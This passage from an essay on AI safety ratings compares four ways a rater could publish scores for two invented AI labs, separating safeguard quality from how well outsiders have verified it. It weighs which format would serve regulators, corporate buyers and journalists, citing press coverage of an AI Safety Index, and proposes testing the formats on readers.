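Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every ESG rater use the same method because doing so would lock in an imperfect measure, invite companies to manipulate it and discourage improvements. They also argue that the existing ratings contain some real information despite the noise, especially about the relationship between ESG performance and stock returns. AI scorecards could likewise keep different methods but publish their evidence in a common format, so that readers can see whether two raters disagree about the facts or about what matters.

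### Four ways to publish the result

The rater could publish the invented labs' results in any of these forms:

| Format | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| One discounted number | 66 | 67 |
| Undiscounted score with evidence grades | 80 (two low, one very low) | 70 (two moderate, one low) |
| Range | 58 to 92 | 60 to 75 |
| Separate scores by type of evidence | Claimed 85, inferred 70, nothing verified | Verified 70, claimed 70 |

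A single discounted number is the easiest result to quote, but it is the hardest for a regulator to act on because it doesn't separate the quality of a lab's safeguards from the reliability of the evidence for them. Lab A's 66 could equally belong to a lab with mediocre safeguards that outsiders had checked thoroughly. Lab A needs an audit, while the other lab would need better safeguards.

Evidence grades solve that problem by reporting performance and certainty separately, as GRADE does in medicine and Moody's V Scores did in finance. But readers still have no rule for choosing between labs when the two conflict, for example when Lab A has the higher score and Lab B has the better grade.

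Readers can also use a range in opposite ways, depending on whether they look at its midpoint or its low end. A range needs an explanation of what it covers. Lab A reaches its upper limit of 92 only if every uncertain score is at the top of its range, which is very unlikely.

Separate scores show most clearly what each lab has proved, but readers can compare them unfairly. For example, Lab A's claimed score of 85 covers testing and safeguards, while Lab B's claimed score of 70 covers only whistleblower protection. The publisher should therefore show the type of evidence for each indicator and compare averages only when they cover the same indicators.

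This last format would probably be the most useful to a regulator, which could use the verified scores to decide which labs need less supervision and the list of unverified claims to decide what to inspect. For a rule with a threshold, such as a licensing rule, the low end of the range would be more useful, as long as the regulator had decided in advance how cautious to be.

A company buying an AI system needs information about a specific product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the index's scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in production. Separate scores for each indicator would let a buyer skip those that don't apply and ask the seller for proof of the rest. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose customers add their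 own safety controls. A buyer with a capable security team might reasonably give less weight to the developer's safeguards than a buyer without one should.

Journalists usually need something short. Axios reported the overall letter grades and changes in rank near the top of its article, and explained further down that the grades relied largely on public material and company disclosures and that four companies hadn't answered the survey. The article was accurate, but readers couldn't tell which grades depended most on unchecked claims. A headline can leave out even more. The headline of Kulp (2025), *It's 'kind of jarring'*, which covered the previous edition, said that some labs had earned "some of the worst grades possible on an existential safety index". Existential safety was only one of several domains in that index.

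These articles suggest that people who quote a score will rarely repeat a caveat from the methods section. They are more likely to repeat a short label, such as "80, none verified" for Lab A and "70, two-thirds verified" for Lab B. The label should state the share of the total weight that outsiders have checked, so that a rater can't improve it by adding trivial verified indicators. It still wouldn't show how good the checks were, so it should link to the full evidence grades.

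Other evidence suggests that readers need explicit labels. In a later publication, the OECD says that users easily and often misinterpret composite indexes because they can't see how the numbers were produced. If these users are as unsuspicious of missing information as the players in Jin, Luca and Martin's experiment, they might overlook an empty "verified" column, so writing "nobody outside the company has checked this" there would be safer than leaving it blank.

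None of this shows which of the four formats works best, but a publisher could test them cheaply before its next edition. It could show the invented labs to several hundred people, each randomly assigned one format, and ask which lab they would inspect first, which they would buy from, and how much of Lab A's score an outsider had confirmed. If most people who saw a range still thought someone had checked Lab A's safeguards, the publisher would know that the range wasn't enough to prevent that misunderstanding.
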